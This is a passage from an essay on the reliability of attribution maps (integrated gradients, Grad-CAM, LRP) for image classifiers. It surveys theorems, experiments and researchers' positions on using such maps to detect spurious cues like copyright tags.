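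A worst case may be rare among networks that people train. Bilodeau and colleagues address this with a proof and an experiment. They prove that, for a very simple family of functions with one random coefficient and for suitable baselines, the sign of the attribution disagrees with the direction of the model's response in 25% to 50% of cases. They also trained ten networks on each of three collections of small pictures, changed single pixels by up to 10% of their range, and compared the resulting changes in output with the maps. Integrated gradients, SHAP, gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME were all close to random guessing.

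These experiments are limited evidence about a copyright tag. They tested small changes to one pixel at a time, which give a weak and noisy signal, while a tag covers many pixels and people read maps by region. The theorem does extend to groups of pixels, but it doesn't directly cover Grad-CAM or most versions of LRP, because their attributions need not add up to the difference from a baseline. There is therefore no proof that those methods fail or that they work.

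Bilodeau and colleagues leave two ways open. For a small enough change, the plain gradient answers correctly whether the score responds, because that is what a gradient measures. For larger changes, one can run the model repeatedly. If the score can change by at most L for each unit of change in a pixel, the question covers changes up to δ, and a response of at least ε matters, then *n* random trials detect the dependence with a probability of

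1 − (1 − 2ε/(Lδ))ⁿ

and never raise a false alarm. With L = 1, δ = 0.05 and ε = 0.01, five trials give 92%. For ten pixels that can change together, Bilodeau and colleagues estimate about 20,000 trials for 90%.

It takes only one trial to answer the narrower question of whether a classifier still detects this horse when grass replaces the tag. The theorem doesn't apply to this test because the answer doesn't come from a map. The result covers only that change, though, and removing one cue can miss a dependence when another cue takes its place. The theorem is therefore a reason not to infer what a classifier relies on directly from a map, but a map can still help in choosing what to edit.

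### Different methods and equally accurate models

Two methods can produce very different maps of the same prediction, which Barez and colleagues give as one reason for caution. When the methods measure different things, as in the hull-and-water calculations, the disagreement is harmless only for users who know which measure they need. Someone who just wants "the reason" has no basis for choosing between the maps.

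Maps can also differ between models that make similar predictions. Re Depaolini and Hasson (*Non-Identifiability of Explanations from Model Behavior in Deep Networks*, 2026) studied networks that predict how real a computer-generated picture looks to people. They used six existing networks of different designs and 1,367 pictures that 25 people had rated. For each design, they kept the image-processing layers fixed and trained a small final part ten times, with different random starts and different divisions of the pictures.

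Within one design, the Grad-CAM maps agreed well, with average correlations between 0.78 and 0.99. Agreement between designs was mostly weak to moderate. When the researchers instead masked small areas and recorded the change in the predicted rating, the correlations between designs were near zero, except for a correlation of 0.35 between two closely related networks.

Agreement within a design would probably be lower after full retraining, because the fixed layers gave every version the same feature maps. The near-zero values may be too low, since the masking maps were very detailed and came from only one version of each design. The six designs also differed in accuracy, so the fairest comparison is between two of the best, Barlow Twins and DenseNet161, whose predictions correlated with the human ratings at 0.62 and 0.63.

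Even these two did not use quite the same information. People's ratings of realism were closely related to their ratings of picture quality. After the researchers removed the part quality could explain, the correlations fell to 0.24 for Barlow Twins and 0.16 for DenseNet161. For VGG16 and VGG19, they fell almost to zero, which suggests those networks mainly tracked quality.

Different maps may therefore be correct descriptions of different models. The Fisher vector classifier and the deep network found horses about equally well, but the difference between their maps revealed that the Fisher vector classifier relied on a copyright tag. Disagreement between maps does undermine conclusions about the world drawn from a single model. Re Depaolini and Hasson conclude that such maps are weak evidence about how people judge pictures, because a network can predict people's judgements using different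 features from the ones people use.

Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026) prove a general result about this kind of instability in *The Attribution Impossibility*, mostly with tabular data in mind. When two features are strongly correlated, models of nearly equal quality can rank them in opposite orders, so a ranking that stays the same across models must be wrong about some of them. If the two features are interchangeable, retraining reverses their order half the time.

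Their remedy is to average the attributions of at least 25 models and report such features as tied. This is sensible for someone who wants to know which features are useful in the data. But a hospital that uses one classifier needs to know which of the two features that classifier relies on, and an average doesn't show that.

Developers can also deliberately alter a model so that its maps change while its predictions stay the same.

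### Positions on the use of maps

Samek, Müller and Lapuschkin, who helped to develop LRP, regard maps as a practical diagnostic tool because maps have helped them find cues such as the copyright tag and the padding around aeroplanes. In 2026, Müller and his co-authors in the Schnake group still use attributions to find and repair Clever Hans predictors. They remove the cue from the picture before the classifier receives it, so that the cue can't return by another route inside the network. They acknowledge that the quality of an explanation is still hard to assess. Such successes show that maps can help researchers find real faults, but not how often maps give false leads or miss cues.

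Haufe and his colleagues consider current methods unfit for diagnosis until researchers formally define what an explanation should establish. They point out that a regulator may ask whether sex or race unduly affects a decision, a doctor whether a cue has biological meaning, and a developer which inputs the model could do without. They want researchers to start from such a question, state it as a mathematical problem, and only then design a method and test it on data with a known answer. Chaszczewicz finds that the field has usually worked in the opposite order, judging early methods by how their maps looked and questioning their reliability later.

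This criticism is convincing when someone offers a map as proof. It is a weaker reason to stop using maps to form suspicions, which don't need a formal guarantee if they are then tested by editing the image. Haufe and colleagues accept that highlighted features can be sensible starting points, but only for methods that meet their requirement.

Rudin goes further and recommends building models that people can understand from the start, at least for high-stakes decisions. She argues that an explanation that matched an opaque model perfectly would be equivalent to the model, so any simpler explanation must be wrong somewhere. Her group has developed image classifiers that compare parts of a photograph with typical parts from the training pictures. The comparison is part of the decision rather than a reconstruction made afterwards, but a person may still have to work out whether two parts match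 in shape, texture or colour.

Haufe and colleagues object that simple models can be misread too. In the classifier f = x₁ − x₂, for example, nobody can tell from the weight of −1 that x₂ only removes noise. They add that simplicity still helps by reducing the number of features to investigate. Rudin's advice is most useful to someone who has yet to build a classifier and can match the accuracy of an opaque one, but it doesn't help a hospital that has to assess a finished product.

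Barez and colleagues consider maps useful for "triage, debugging, and initial auditing" but not sufficient to explain a model's internal computation. For that, they recommend mechanistic interpretability, which changes a network's internal parts to find out how they produce its behaviour. They acknowledge that this method requires a lot of resources and often gives incomplete explanations.

Screening is the least demanding of these uses, because a false alarm leads only to an unnecessary edit test. A missed cue is more serious, since people may stop looking when the maps show nothing suspicious. That is a poor reason to stop, because in watermark experiments by Clark and colleagues, the methods attributed substantially less importance to the mark when the colour values were inverted.
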